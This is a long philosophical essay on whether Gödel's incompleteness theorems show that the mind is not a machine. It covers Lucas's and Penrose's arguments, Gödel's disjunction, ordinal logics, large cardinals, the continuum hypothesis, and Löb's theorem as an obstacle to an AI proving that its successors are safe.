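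Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives an example of how hard it can be to judge whether a system is consistent. The example is Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, added as an axiom. This system is consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true, so nobody knew whether the system was consistent.

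The same construction works for any program p. It adds the axiom "p never halts" to Peano arithmetic. If p halts, writing out its run gives a proof in Peano arithmetic that it halts, which contradicts the new axiom. If p never halts, the axiom is true, and no contradiction follows from true statements. The new system is therefore consistent exactly if p never halts, so anyone who could tell for every formal system whether it is consistent could solve the halting problem. Koellner points out that Lucas cannot assume this ability at the start of his argument, because that would already assume the conclusion.

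Lucas has an answer to doubts about consistency. Gödel's second theorem prevents a system from proving its own consistency, but people can also argue informally from outside the system, and Lucas thinks we have to assume our own consistency if we are to think at all. Even if we accept this, a person who knows that her own reasoning is consistent cannot conclude that F is consistent unless she knows that F captures her reasoning. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out this gap in 1967, noting that Gödel's theorems leave open the possibility that she is a machine but cannot tell which one.

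Chalmers thinks that she might be able to identify F by scanning her brain, but that this would not help Lucas. The scan gives her information from outside F. A machine that ran F and received the same scan could also conclude, without contradiction, that F is consistent. Lucas's argument needs her to identify F from her own mathematical reasoning alone, and introspection doesn't give anyone a description of the algorithm running in their head.

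### Fallible minds

Turing's own answer was that people make mistakes. Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems, so if human reasoning is inconsistent, the theorem does not apply to it or to a machine that copies it. Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. Under the usual rules of logic, an inconsistent system can prove any sentence, including its own Gödel sentence.

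Lucas replies that people who discover a contradiction in their beliefs withdraw something, whereas an inconsistent system would assert anything. He regards human contradictions as malfunctions, not as part of how the mind normally works. He also considers a machine with a rule for hiding its inconsistency, such as one that discards the longer proof whenever it has proved both a statement and its negation. He finds such a rule arbitrary, and thinks a rational mind would instead give up the faulty axiom for good.

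This is a fair reply to the suggestion that people are literally inconsistent formal systems, but it also raises a problem for Lucas's first premise. People who correct their mistakes often withdraw earlier statements, and a program can be written to do the same, but a formal system never withdraws a theorem. It isn't obvious which of such a program's statements should count as the theorems of F. They could be everything it ever asserts, which may well include contradictions, or only the statements it never withdraws, which may be impossible for any program to list.

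Chalmers rejects this reply for a different reason. If human error were the argument's only flaw, he writes, some of our arithmetical competence would be beyond any sound system, and we would grasp Gödel sentences because we are unsound. He finds it much more plausible that the argument has another flaw.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel was more careful than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human mind could ever solve, or both. He called such problems "absolutely" unsolvable because no change of axioms would bring them within human reach.

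The proof starts with an idealised mathematician who has unlimited time and paper and never makes a mistake. Let K be the set of everything she could ever prove, and assume that everything in K is true. If no machine produces exactly the statements in K, her mind surpasses every machine. If some machine does, then K is the set of theorems of a sound formal system, and by Gödel's theorem some true statement of arithmetic is not in K. The negation of that statement is false, so it is not in K either, and she can never settle the question. Both conclusions could also hold together, since she might surpass every machine and still be unable to solve every problem.

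Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that human reason can settle every mathematical question, but he did not think he could prove either claim. Koellner quotes his view that two alternatives, that the mind surpasses every machine or that some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, are both "very decidedly opposed to materialist philosophy". In the first case, Gödel reasoned, the mind cannot be reducible to the brain, which looks like a machine with finitely many parts. In the second, he argued, mathematics cannot be our own creation, because a creator would know all the properties of what he creates.

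Neither inference is very convincing. The brain might be physical without being computable, which is roughly what Penrose came to believe. And people do create things without knowing their properties, as when they write a program and can't work out whether it will halt.

To examine the disjunction precisely, Koellner uses a formal system called EAT, which adds to Peano arithmetic axioms about truth and about what the idealised mathematician can prove. Under these axioms, she knows every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than the observable universe has particles, and draws every consequence of what she knows. She proves only truths, and whenever she proves something, she knows that she has proved it. Koellner does not defend this picture of the mind, and he is sceptical of the terms of the whole debate. He grants the picture because Lucas's side would want it, and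 if their argument fails even under such favourable assumptions, it is unlikely to succeed under weaker ones.

The logician William Reinhardt showed in the 1980s that Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EAT. He also proved that it is consistent with EAT that some Turing machine produces exactly what the mathematician can prove, so EAT's axioms cannot prove that the mind is not a machine. Timothy Carlson later proved that it is even consistent for the mathematician to know that some machine does this. But EAT implies that she cannot know of any particular machine that it does. Lucas had a good argument that we cannot know which machine we are, but he mistook it for an argument that we are not machines.

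### Penrose's first argument

Penrose discussed the subject in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and at greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His first, cautious conclusion was that mathematicians do not find truths by using an algorithm that they could know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this, and it follows from the axioms of EAT. But it does not rule out that mathematicians use a sound algorithm that they could never know to be sound.

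Penrose tried to close this gap by arguing that we could check any such algorithm piece by piece. If F consists of axioms and rules, we must find each axiom obvious and each rule valid, since we supposedly rely on them, so we would see that F as a whole is sound. Chalmers objects that F might be a simulation of an entire brain that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Mathematicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules that yield the same statements, but the rules may be as complicated as the brain itself, and nobody could tell by looking at them whether they were valid.

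In his reply to the critics, Penrose (1996) says he meant only that a sound but unknowable algorithm was far-fetched, not that it was logically impossible. Such an algorithm would have to cope with mathematics well beyond the standard axioms of set theory. Our distant ancestors had no use for such mathematics, so natural selection could not have favoured the algorithm directly. Penrose suggests that selection instead favoured a general quality of understanding, which helped with hunting and building and turned out to work for set theory too.

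That is plausible, but Penrose also needs this general understanding to be non-computational, and the story about evolution gives no reason to think it is. Selection might equally have favoured a general-purpose learning program. Penrose thought it just as hard to see how anyone could arrive at the algorithm by deliberately building an AI, but recent evidence counts against this. In 2026, AI systems trained mainly on text and problem-solving, with no explicit algorithm for mathematical insight, proved major theorems. These systems are not the complete algorithm Penrose had in mind, which would capture everything people could ever prove, but they make it seem less far-fetched that training could produce a mathematician whose inner workings no one can survey.

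### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a more ingenious argument that most reviewers missed. In this argument, the mathematician only has to consider what would follow if F matched her mathematical ability. She doesn't have to inspect F or know that it does match, so the argument avoids both Putnam's and Benacerraf's objections.

She supposes that she is F, meaning that F captures every method of proof open to people. She takes her methods to be sound, so F must be sound too. She then forms F′ by adding the statement "I am F" to F. The statement is true on her supposition, and adding a truth to a sound system leaves it sound. So F′ is sound, which means that its Gödel sentence is true and F′ cannot prove it. But she has just derived that sentence using only her own methods and the supposition that she is F. F′ contains both, so F′ can prove it. From this contradiction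 she concludes that she is not F and, since F could have been any formal system, that she is not a formal system at all.

Chalmers found no obvious flaw in this argument and thought it deserved far more attention than the earlier ones. He eventually traced the contradiction to the seemingly harmless statement "my methods are sound." Drawing on discussions with the critic Daryl McCullough, he showed that a reasoner who is completely certain of her own consistency falls into contradiction whether or not she is a machine.

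The proof uses a sentence S that amounts to "I do not believe S", where "believe" means "am completely certain of". The reasoner can do basic arithmetic, which is enough to construct S, and she can draw simple inferences about her own beliefs. She thinks, "If I believed S, I would believe that I do not believe it. I would also believe that I do believe it, because I know my own beliefs, so my beliefs would be inconsistent. But I am certain that they are consistent, so I do not believe S. That is what S says, so S is true." She now believes S, so by her own reasoning her beliefs are inconsistent. The proof does not assume that a program could reproduce her thinking. Chalmers concludes that we may well be sound, but that we cannot know it with the complete certainty that Penrose's argument requires.

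Penrose answers that this proves too much, since mathematicians obviously trust their methods of proof. He thinks the contradiction comes from letting a reasoner judge every kind of sentence. He restricts his own argument to statements that a given Turing machine never halts, which excludes S because S is about belief. He imagines an oracle that asserts such a statement whenever it is true and asserts nothing else. The oracle could privately reflect that all its assertions are true, and no contradiction would follow.

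The example shows that a reasoner can consistently trust itself if it keeps to a limited class of assertions, but not that the argument against F still works under that restriction. The reasoning about F′ depends on "I am F", which is not a statement about whether one Turing machine halts. It also applies the notions of truth and provability to statements that themselves involve those notions. Allowing this without restriction produces the liar paradox, the puzzle of whether "This sentence is false" is true. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds that Penrose seems to need an unrestricted notion of truth, in which case his premises are inconsistent. The usual ways of restricting it either invalidate his reasoning or add further assumptions.

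Gödel hoped that solving the paradoxes would lead to a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. To test this, Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, set up a system called DTK, where "true" and "provable" can safely be applied to statements that contain those words. In DTK, Gödel's disjunction is provable, Penrose's second argument is invalid, and neither half of the disjunction can be proved or refuted on its own. Koellner found that stronger axioms about provability do not change this, and he gives reasons to think that other plausible theories of truth would not either.

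According to *Penrose New Argument and Paradox*, no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of Penrose's argument, but his broader strategy does yield a sound argument that the mind is not a machine within a reasonable theory of truth. That argument depends on a pathological feature of the theory, which makes the argument hard to believe. A defender of Penrose would have to explain why anyone should accept that feature as a fact about human reasoning.

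Savelyev (2018), in *Non-Computability of Human Intelligence*, tries to do without Gödel's theorem. He first shows how a simple version of Penrose's argument fails. An experimenter gives a subject the description of a Turing machine and tells him that it computes his answers. The subject replies that he is sound, so if the machine does compute his answers, it must be sound too, and its Gödel sentence must be true. But he has no grounds to assert that sentence outright, because he has only the experimenter's word that the machine computes his answers. If he asserts it anyway, he is no longer sound.

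Savelyev proves that at least some human subject placed in a simple physical set-up cannot be both computable and sound in a certain limited sense. This improves on Lucas and Penrose, who require a stronger kind of soundness. But someone who accepts the theorem can still conclude that the subject is computable and sometimes wrong, which was already Turing's position.

### Programmers as halting oracles

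More recent writers start from programming instead of logic. They publish mostly on Mind Matters, a website of the Discovery Institute, an American organisation that promotes intelligent design. One of them, Jonathan Bartlett, proposed to model the human mind as a halting oracle. People cannot answer every halting question, since anyone can turn an unsolved mathematical problem into a program that searches for a solution, and nobody knows whether that program halts. In *Human intelligence as a halting oracle* (Mind Matters, 2018), the engineer Eric Holloway replies that people might be "partial halting oracles". An oracle that cannot answer one question, or even infinitely many, may still answer more than any program can.

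The idea is coherent but needs evidence, and Holloway offers some in Mind Matters' *Human Ingenuity vs. the Computer's Halting Problem* (2021). He says it is difficult to prove formally that even a very simple program halts, yet programmers routinely write complex programs that would be useless if programmers could not reason reliably about halting. He admits that as a student he thought he could work out whether any program would halt by watching it and thinking hard enough, and that he was wrong.

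People cannot always work out whether a short program halts. A Collatz sequence can start from any positive whole number. If a number in the sequence is even, the next number is half of it, and if it is odd, the next is three times it plus one. Starting from 6 gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, after which the sequence repeats 4, 2, 1 forever. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number leads to 1. A short program can search for a second cycle, trying more and more starting numbers for longer and longer, and halt if it finds one. Generations of mathematicians and programmers failed to work out whether this program halts.

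Holloway can say that the Collatz program is one of the questions the human oracle cannot answer. But he could say the same of any failure, so no failure would count against his view. Human successes do not support it either, because ordinary programs also answer infinitely many halting questions. For example, a simple checker could approve every program whose only loops count down from some number to zero, and give no answer for the rest. Programmers seem to do something similar. They write loops that they already have reason to expect will end, and they avoid code they cannot follow. This is very different from judging any program they are given, and their software still sometimes freezes.

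He also suggests that a faster search for useful programs could be a practical sign of an oracle. A computer that searches through all possible programs wastes time on those that never halt, and even a partial oracle would help it avoid some of them. But any good rule of thumb for spotting endless loops would also speed up the search, so a speedup alone would not show that an oracle was involved.

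A sceptic tells Holloway that the halting proof must apply to him too. Holloway correctly replies that a similar construction would defeat even a device holding a complete table of halting answers for ordinary programs, and that this would not show the table was missing. The construction limits a person only if she is computable. But Holloway also argues that if people can beat every algorithm at halting questions, they must have access to an infinite, non-physical realm, and he offers nothing to support the claim that people can do this.

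Unlike Bartlett and Holloway, the programmer Winston Ewert, who writes for the same site, holds that human problem-solving is an algorithm. According to Mind Matters' *AGI, the Halting Problem and the Human Mind*, he infers from the halting theorem that an algorithm can only create algorithms less sophisticated than itself. On this view, AI could never exceed its human makers, even by improving itself, and human minds must come from something greater, which he takes to be beyond algorithms. He made the same case in an interview that Intelligent Design the Future rebroadcast in August 2026 as *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits*.

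Ewert's inference fails on his own measure of sophistication, the ability to answer halting questions. Suppose program A answers them by searching for proofs in Peano arithmetic. A can write a program B that does the same with one extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. B answers every question that A answers and at least one more, which is whether a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic ever halts. However, A cannot prove beforehand that B is trustworthy. Ewert also predicted that AI would keep growing more sophisticated without surpassing people. That prediction looks poor, at least in mathematics, after a year in which AI settled problems that specialists had been unable to settle for decades.

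### What AI's proofs can and cannot show

Those results do not refute Lucas and Penrose, at least not directly. When an AI proves a theorem and a proof checker accepts it, the theorem follows from the checker's axioms, so a machine that generated every possible proof would eventually reach it too. Lucas's argument concerns the one sentence that a given machine cannot produce, and he never denied that machines could prove theorems of this other kind, or that they could do so better than people.

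Lucas expects an AI to fail on the Gödel sentence of a formal system that captures everything the AI could ever assert. That system is different from the axioms of a proof checker, because an AI that writes proofs for the checker also makes informal claims, tries out ideas and discusses the axioms themselves. The AI can explain, as a logician would, that the Gödel sentence of the checker's axioms is true if the axioms are consistent, and it may add that they probably are. To test Lucas's claim directly, we would have to find out whether a person can recognise the system covering all the AI's assertions as consistent when the AI cannot. Nobody knows how a person would do this for a network with billions of adjustable numbers.

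Human successes don't test the argument either. Nearly all published theorems can be derived from ZFC, so a single formal system can prove them too. The invention of methods may be a better place to look for something non-computable. Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, quotes Turing's 1947 remark that a mathematician faced with a hard problem would "search around and find new methods of proof". Copeland asks whether an idealised community of mathematicians, given unlimited time and paper, would produce its new methods in a computable order. We can't answer this from the historical record, because any finite list of methods is computable.

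Against Professional Philosophy's *Creativistic Philosophy* (2026) makes a related argument, prompted by the spread of AI programming. No algorithm lists all the computable functions that give an answer for every input, and the essay concludes that no universal algorithm covers every possible pattern. The theorem is correct, because given such a list, one could define a new function whose value at n is one more than the nth function's value at n. The new function would be computable and always give an answer, yet differ from every function on the list. But the same limit applies to human programmers unless they can recognise every program that always halts, and the Collatz problem suggests that they can't.

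Rapaport observes that only a mathematical argument could prove cognition non-computable, and that no such argument has won the general acceptance that the halting theorem has. He concludes that logic gives no reason to think AI will fall short of human intelligence. His conclusion is about the arguments made so far and does not show that the mind is computable, a question that EAT and DTK leave open.

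### What would follow for a superintelligence

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that Lucas's argument, if correct, would refute "strong artificial intelligence", the view that a machine could in principle have the same cognitive abilities as a human. The argument would not rule out superintelligence, because a machine could far exceed people at virtually everything else and still be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence.

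Such a computer, however, could not escape the limits of computation, and only a superintelligence with a non-computational element might. Lucas thought that people might build one. If a sufficiently complicated system of valves and relays began to answer its own Gödel question correctly, he would say that its makers had created a mind, which was no longer a machine in his sense of the word. Penrose looked for the non-computational element in unknown physics that he believed the brain uses. If that physics exists, engineers might be able to use it too.

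Even then, a person could go beyond every program and still fall far short of solving the halting problem. Holloway's partial oracles illustrate the wide range of abilities between the two. A person who could see the truth of one sentence that a particular machine misses might still be baffled by the Collatz program, and a superintelligence built on the same principle might fail on some other problem.

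If human minds are computable, Gödel's disjunction implies that some problems are absolutely unsolvable for us, even with unlimited time. A superintelligence might settle some of them by reasoning from principles that go beyond everything an idealised human would ever accept as proved, though it would have unsolvable problems of its own. People could still get the same answers by following its program step by step with pencil and paper, and in that sense Deutsch is right that nothing it computes is closed to us. But they could not prove by their own methods that the answers were correct, and would have to decide on other grounds whether to believe them.

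## Adding new axioms to get past incompleteness

A superintelligence might prove more than mathematicians can just by starting from more axioms. The first new axiom could be the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic already believes this, but by Gödel's second theorem the system cannot prove it. Adding the statement to Peano arithmetic (level 0) gives a stronger system (level 1). Level 1 cannot prove its own consistency either, so level 2 adds the statement that level 1 is consistent, and so on.

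The process continues past the whole-numbered levels. One program can list the axioms of levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, so together they form a single formal system, called level ω (omega) after the first infinite ordinal. This system can't prove its own consistency either, and adding its consistency as an axiom gives level ω + 1. Ordinals continue the counting after the whole numbers, through ω + 1 and ω + 2 to ω × 2, and later to ω² and far beyond. Every countdown from any ordinal reaches zero after finitely many steps. For example, the first step down from ω has to land on a whole number. Mathematicians call an ordering in which every countdown ends a well-order.

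### Intuition and ingenuity

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing asked how much of arithmetic a sequence of systems could prove if each had more axioms than those before it. He introduced ordinal logics, which assign a system to each ordinal, "to avoid as far as possible the effects" of Gödel's theorem.

Turing thought that mathematicians use two faculties, intuition and ingenuity. Intuition produces judgments without conscious reasoning, and these are often but not always correct. Ingenuity arranges propositions and drawings so that the intuitive steps become hard to doubt. For instance, a mathematician may feel sure that every whole number splits into primes in only one way. A detailed proof reaches the same conclusion through smaller judgments that are less open to criticism.

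Before Gödel, some people hoped to replace all intuitive judgments in mathematics with a finite number of rules. Finding a proof would then take only ingenuity, or just patience, since a machine can search through all possible proofs. Gödel's theorem shows that no such set of rules is enough. Turing therefore looked for a logic that still used intuition, but as little as possible and only at clearly marked points. In an ordinal logic, the mathematician uses intuition to recognise that a piece of text is a valid notation for an ordinal, and all the other steps are mechanical.

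Notations are necessary because expressing "level ω is consistent" as a statement of arithmetic requires specifying a program that lists the axioms of level ω. A notation for an infinite ordinal is roughly such a program. It generates notations for smaller ordinals that lead up to the infinite one. Many programs can stand for the same ordinal, and some programs that look like notations stand for no ordinal because a countdown through them can go on forever.

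Turing proved that no algorithm can tell which notations are valid. If one could, a program could list all the valid notations and construct a notation for the sum of the ordinals they represent. That sum would be larger than any of those ordinals, so its notation would be valid but missing from the list, which is a contradiction.

This negative result leaves room for his project to succeed. If an algorithm could recognise the valid notations, a single program could generate every theorem of every level. All the levels together would then amount to one sound formal system, which would be incomplete by Gödel's theorem. Since no algorithm can recognise the valid notations, the levels together might prove every truth of arithmetic.

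### Every truth at some level

Turing showed that for every true statement of the form "program p never halts", some notation for level ω + 1 gives a system that proves it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* points out that the trick behind the proof works even at level 1. Suppose that a program p never halts. A second program lists the axioms of Peano arithmetic while running p, and adds the axiom 0 = 1 if p ever halts. Call the system it lists PA\*. Because p never halts, PA\* has the same axioms as Peano arithmetic. Adding "PA\* is consistent" to Peano arithmetic gives a new system, which can prove that if p halted, PA\* would contain 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. Since the new system has the consistency of PA\* as an axiom, it can prove that p never halts.

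The added axiom is true, and in one sense it states only that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But knowing that PA\* is the same system as Peano arithmetic requires already knowing that p never halts.

Turing's own construction uses the trick at level ω, the first infinite level. His notation generates 0, 1, 2 and so on for as long as p keeps running. If p stopped, the notation would instead refer to a level above itself, so level ω would prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent. Level ω + 1 includes the axiom that level ω is consistent, so it can prove that p never stops. *Progressions of theories*, a post on a mailing list for logicians, points out that the infinitely many consistency statements below ω are "not used at all" in this proof. The construction goes up to ω only because that is the first level where a non-standard list of axioms can enter.

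Turing saw the problem and wrote that the completeness theorem "as usual is of no value". The completeness theorem showed that his logic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem if Fermat's theorem was true, but only by accepting a certain formula as a notation, which meant assuming that Fermat's theorem was true.

He had also hoped to reach more complicated truths, such as "program q halts on every input". For this he used a principle stronger than consistency, called local reflection, which adds to a system T the axiom "if T proves φ, then φ" for each statement φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument that this is not enough. If T proves φ, the axiom adds nothing, because φ is already a theorem. If T does not prove φ, then a program searching for a proof of φ never halts, and the axiom follows from that fact. So local reflection, however often it is repeated, proves only what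 follows from Peano arithmetic plus all true statements that particular programs never halt. These do not settle every question about whether a program halts on all its inputs.

In *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories* (1962), the American logician Solomon Feferman succeeded with a slightly different principle called uniform reflection. For any property φ of numbers, it adds the axiom "for every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)". A system may prove φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and every later case separately but be unable to prove that φ holds for all numbers. With uniform reflection, we can prove that φ holds for all numbers by showing that T has a proof for each case. Feferman proved that repeating this principle along suitable notations gives every true statement of arithmetic a proof at some level below ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

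In *Feferman's completeness theorem*, Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) gave simpler proofs and worked out exactly how far the process of adding axioms must continue. This depends on how often a statement alternates between "for every" and "there is". If it starts with "for every" and has three alternating parts, a suitable ordering of length ω + 1 is enough. With five parts, ω² + 1 is enough, and so on.

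These bounds also undermine Turing's suggestion that the ordinal needed to prove a theorem might measure its "depth", though he warned that this "presupposes more than is justified". Because ω + 1 is enough for every true statement that a program never halts, the measure would put Fermat's Last Theorem on the same level as any easy fact of the same form. Pakhomov and colleagues therefore regard the existence of an upper bound as a negative result.

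### The right path already contains the answers

One of the new proofs makes the circularity in Feferman's theorem especially clear. For any statement of arithmetic, Pakhomov and colleagues construct an ordering that is a well-order if and only if the statement is true. Reflection repeated along the ordering then proves the statement. Anyone who knew that the ordering was a well-order would know that the statement was true, but constructing the ordering does not make it any easier to tell whether it is a well-order.

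Fixing one notation for each ordinal does not always avoid the problem, because some choices miss truths that Turing's method could prove. In *Consistency of formal systems*, a post to the same mailing list, the logician Torkel Franzén notes Feferman and Clifford Spector's result that one can repeat uniform reflection through all the ordinals that have computable notations and still fail to prove some true statement that a program never halts. Other choices yield every truth of arithmetic, but according to Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, finding one is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths.

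Later research therefore added an "autonomy" condition, under which a notation may be used only after it has been recognised as valid (Feferman 1998, *Ordinal logics*). This removes the circularity. But if recognising a notation means proving its validity at an earlier level, a program can carry out the whole process, so all the theorems the process ever reaches belong to one formal system, which has its own unprovable truths.

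The same applies to a superintelligence that judges notations by insight. If its behaviour is computable and it never accepts an invalid notation, a program could list every notation it would ever accept, along with every theorem proved at those levels. The list would be incomplete however good the superintelligence was at recognising well-orders.

A superintelligence could still get further than people. In 1936 the German logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent, using very elementary reasoning and one stronger assumption, that every countdown from the ordinal ε₀ ends. ε₀ is the first ordinal beyond all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Someone unsure about Peano arithmetic can look at how these ordinals are built and try to judge whether the assumption holds. Gentzen's proof therefore gives a real reason to believe in consistency, whereas the axiom about PA\* only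 restated the answer in a disguised form.

Logicians have since found similar proofs for much stronger systems, though Walsh writes that they have not yet reached full second-order arithmetic, which deals with arbitrary sets of whole numbers. For each new system, they have to describe a larger ordinal clearly enough to be convincing. A more capable mind might do this much better, and Gödel's theorem does not put any fixed ordinal beyond its reach.

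### Large cardinals

Mathematicians who want to go beyond ZFC need new axioms about sets. The best-studied candidates are large cardinal axioms, which assert that certain extremely large infinities exist. *Large cardinals beyond HOD* (2025) defines large cardinals as infinite numbers whose structural properties make them so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Many of these properties resemble those of the smallest infinity, the size of the set of whole numbers. For example, adding or multiplying finitely many finite numbers never produces an infinite one. Similarly, an inaccessible cardinal is an uncountable infinity that the usual operations of set theory cannot reach from smaller ones.

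Such axioms can settle whether an ordinary program halts. If an inaccessible cardinal exists, ZFC is consistent, so a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC never halts. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that this program never halts.

We can use a new axiom to learn that a program never halts without knowing that the axiom is true. If a consistent system includes Peano arithmetic and proves that a program never halts, then the proof's conclusion is correct. If the program did halt, its finite run would give a proof that it halts, and the system would be inconsistent. Someone who doubts that huge infinities exist can therefore still use a large cardinal axiom to learn that certain programs run forever, provided the axiom is consistent. But a consistent system can wrongly prove that a program halts. For example, adding the false statement "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to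 Peano arithmetic gives a consistent system that proves a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will succeed.

A new axiom may contradict the existing ones. In 1971 Kenneth Kunen proved that a large cardinal axiom Reinhardt had proposed a few years earlier contradicts the axiom of choice, which is part of ZFC. Part of the evidence that the surviving axioms are consistent is that experts have worked with them for decades without finding a contradiction.

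Comparing the axioms with each other also provides evidence. Set theorists rank systems by whether the consistency of one implies the consistency of another. Walsh explains that logicians can construct pairs of systems that cannot be ranked this way, but only with self-reference and similar tricks. The systems that mathematicians have proposed for other reasons can nearly always be ranked in a single order, even when they contradict each other or come from very different ideas about sets. As a result, they do not disagree about arithmetic. The set theorist John Steel, whom Walsh quotes, writes that "there is no divergence at the arithmetic level" in any natural way mathematicians know of moving to stronger systems.

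This pattern suggests that two superintelligences adding new axioms by different natural routes would not reach opposite answers to halting questions. But nobody has a precise definition of "natural", and Walsh allows that the pattern could be an illusion due to a lack of examples. The pattern also does not show that the strongest systems are consistent.

Set theorists are still proposing new axioms. *Large cardinals, structural reflection, and the HOD Conjecture* (2024) introduces exacting cardinals and argues that they are a natural notion. If they exist, some sets cannot be defined even with the help of ordinals. Together with extendible cardinals, another kind of large cardinal, they could be used to refute a conjecture of the set theorist W. Hugh Woodin. The conjecture implies, roughly, that if large enough cardinals exist, definable sets come close to capturing the whole universe of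 sets. The known argument that the two kinds can exist together starts from even stronger axioms that contradict the axiom of choice. *The effects of forcing on exacting and ultraexacting cardinals* (2026) describes it as widely open whether set theorists can get a universe containing both from assumptions compatible with ZFC.

A superintelligence could help with disputes like this by working out the consequences of rival axioms much faster than people can, finding contradictions people have missed, or discovering a simple idea from which several axioms follow. *Large cardinals beyond HOD* already uses the last kind of reasoning to support exacting cardinals, which are equivalent to straightforward strengthenings of older axioms. None of this would prove the new axioms from the old ones, which is impossible if the new ones are really stronger.

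### The continuum hypothesis

Large cardinal axioms do not settle the continuum hypothesis, the most famous question that ZFC leaves open. The hypothesis states that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of whole numbers or the set of all real numbers. Gödel showed in 1938 that ZFC cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it, both assuming that ZFC is consistent. Cohen's method, forcing, extends one universe of sets to another in a controlled way. Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay used forcing a few years later to show that the usual large cardinal axioms also leave the question open.

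The philosopher Penelope Maddy has suggested that set theorists should prefer axioms that increase the strength of their system, a maxim Walsh discusses as a guide to choosing new axioms. It supports adding large cardinal axioms, but it doesn't help decide the continuum hypothesis, because adding either the hypothesis or its negation to ZFC yields a system that is consistent if ZFC is.

Gödel thought that the continuum hypothesis was either true or false and that better axioms would eventually show which. He expected it to turn out false. In a 1947 essay he described two ways people might come to accept a new axiom. They might understand the concept of a set more deeply and see that the axiom is part of it. Or the axiom might have so many verifiable consequences, and make so many problems easier, that they would accept it much as physicists accept a well-supported theory. Feferman disagreed.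 He thought the whole numbers were a clear concept, but that the idea of an arbitrary set of them was too vague for the continuum hypothesis to be a definite mathematical problem.

In *The set-theoretic multiverse* (2011), the set theorist Joel David Hamkins defends a third view, that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe. *Formalism 25* (2025) notes that he considers himself a realist about these universes and gives up only the assumption that there is just one. He regards the continuum hypothesis as already settled by what set theorists know about the universes in which it holds and those in which it fails. In *Is the dream solution to the continuum hypothesis attainable?* (2012), he calls it a "switch" that forcing can turn on or off.

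The "dream solution" to the continuum hypothesis is a new axiom that everyone finds obviously true and that settles whether the hypothesis holds. Hamkins thinks this can no longer happen, because mathematicians have worked extensively both in universes where the hypothesis holds and in universes where it fails. He thinks they would not find an axiom obviously true if it implied that either kind of universe was not legitimate. According to *Hierarchical Multiverse of Sets* (2023), Koellner replies that set theorists never hoped for such a solution. This seems right at least about Gödel, whose second way of justifying an axiom does not require it to be obvious.

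Hamkins's argument is also about what people would accept given their experience so far, and a superintelligence might find reasons that change how mathematicians understand that experience. If Gödel was right, the question has an answer for it to find, but no amount of intelligence would help if the question is too indefinite to have one, as Feferman held.

Settling the dispute over the continuum hypothesis would not by itself let a superintelligence answer any new halting questions. The methods of Gödel and Cohen change which infinite sets exist without changing any facts about whole numbers, so any statement of arithmetic that follows from ZFC plus the continuum hypothesis, or from ZFC plus its negation, already follows from ZFC alone.

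### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

A superintelligence that adopts new axioms or rebuilds itself also has to decide whether to trust the result. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem that limits how far it can use proof to decide. As Pakhomov and colleagues state the theorem for Peano arithmetic, if Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves θ, then θ", then it proves θ.

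For a sound system, every statement of the form "if this system proves θ, then θ" is true. But by Löb's theorem, the system can prove such a statement only when it can already prove θ, in which case the guarantee is useless.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves θ, then θ", and add the negation of θ as an axiom. The enlarged system then proves that Peano arithmetic does not prove θ. This is equivalent to saying that the enlarged system is consistent. The system has therefore proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding the negation of θ leads to a contradiction, Peano arithmetic proves θ.

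Suppose an AI acts only after proving in some formal system T that the action is safe, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's future proofs in advance, so it looks for a general proof that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. T would then have to prove, for each possible action, the statement "if T proves that the action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, T would also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. A sound system proves nothing false, so if T is sound, the AI cannot obtain the general proof. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper on self-modifying AI.

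A successor with more axioms doesn't help. Its system proves everything that T proves, so a general guarantee for that system would also be a guarantee for T.

An AI can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. For example, the second system in Feferman's sequence includes the uniform reflection principle for the first, so an AI that uses the second can accept any successor that uses the first. But if every generation must prove in this way that its successor's system is sound, each must use a weaker system than the one before. An AI that starts at level 5 can have at most five generations of descendants. Even an AI that starts at an infinite level can have only finitely many, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

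The obstacle is serious for an AI that will not act without proof, but less so for one that accepts other kinds of evidence. People trust Peano arithmetic without a proof from weaker assumptions because its axioms seem clearly true and nobody has found a contradiction. An AI could also require its successor to supply an explicit proof with each important decision, but it would have to check these proofs for as long as the successor was at work.

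### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning
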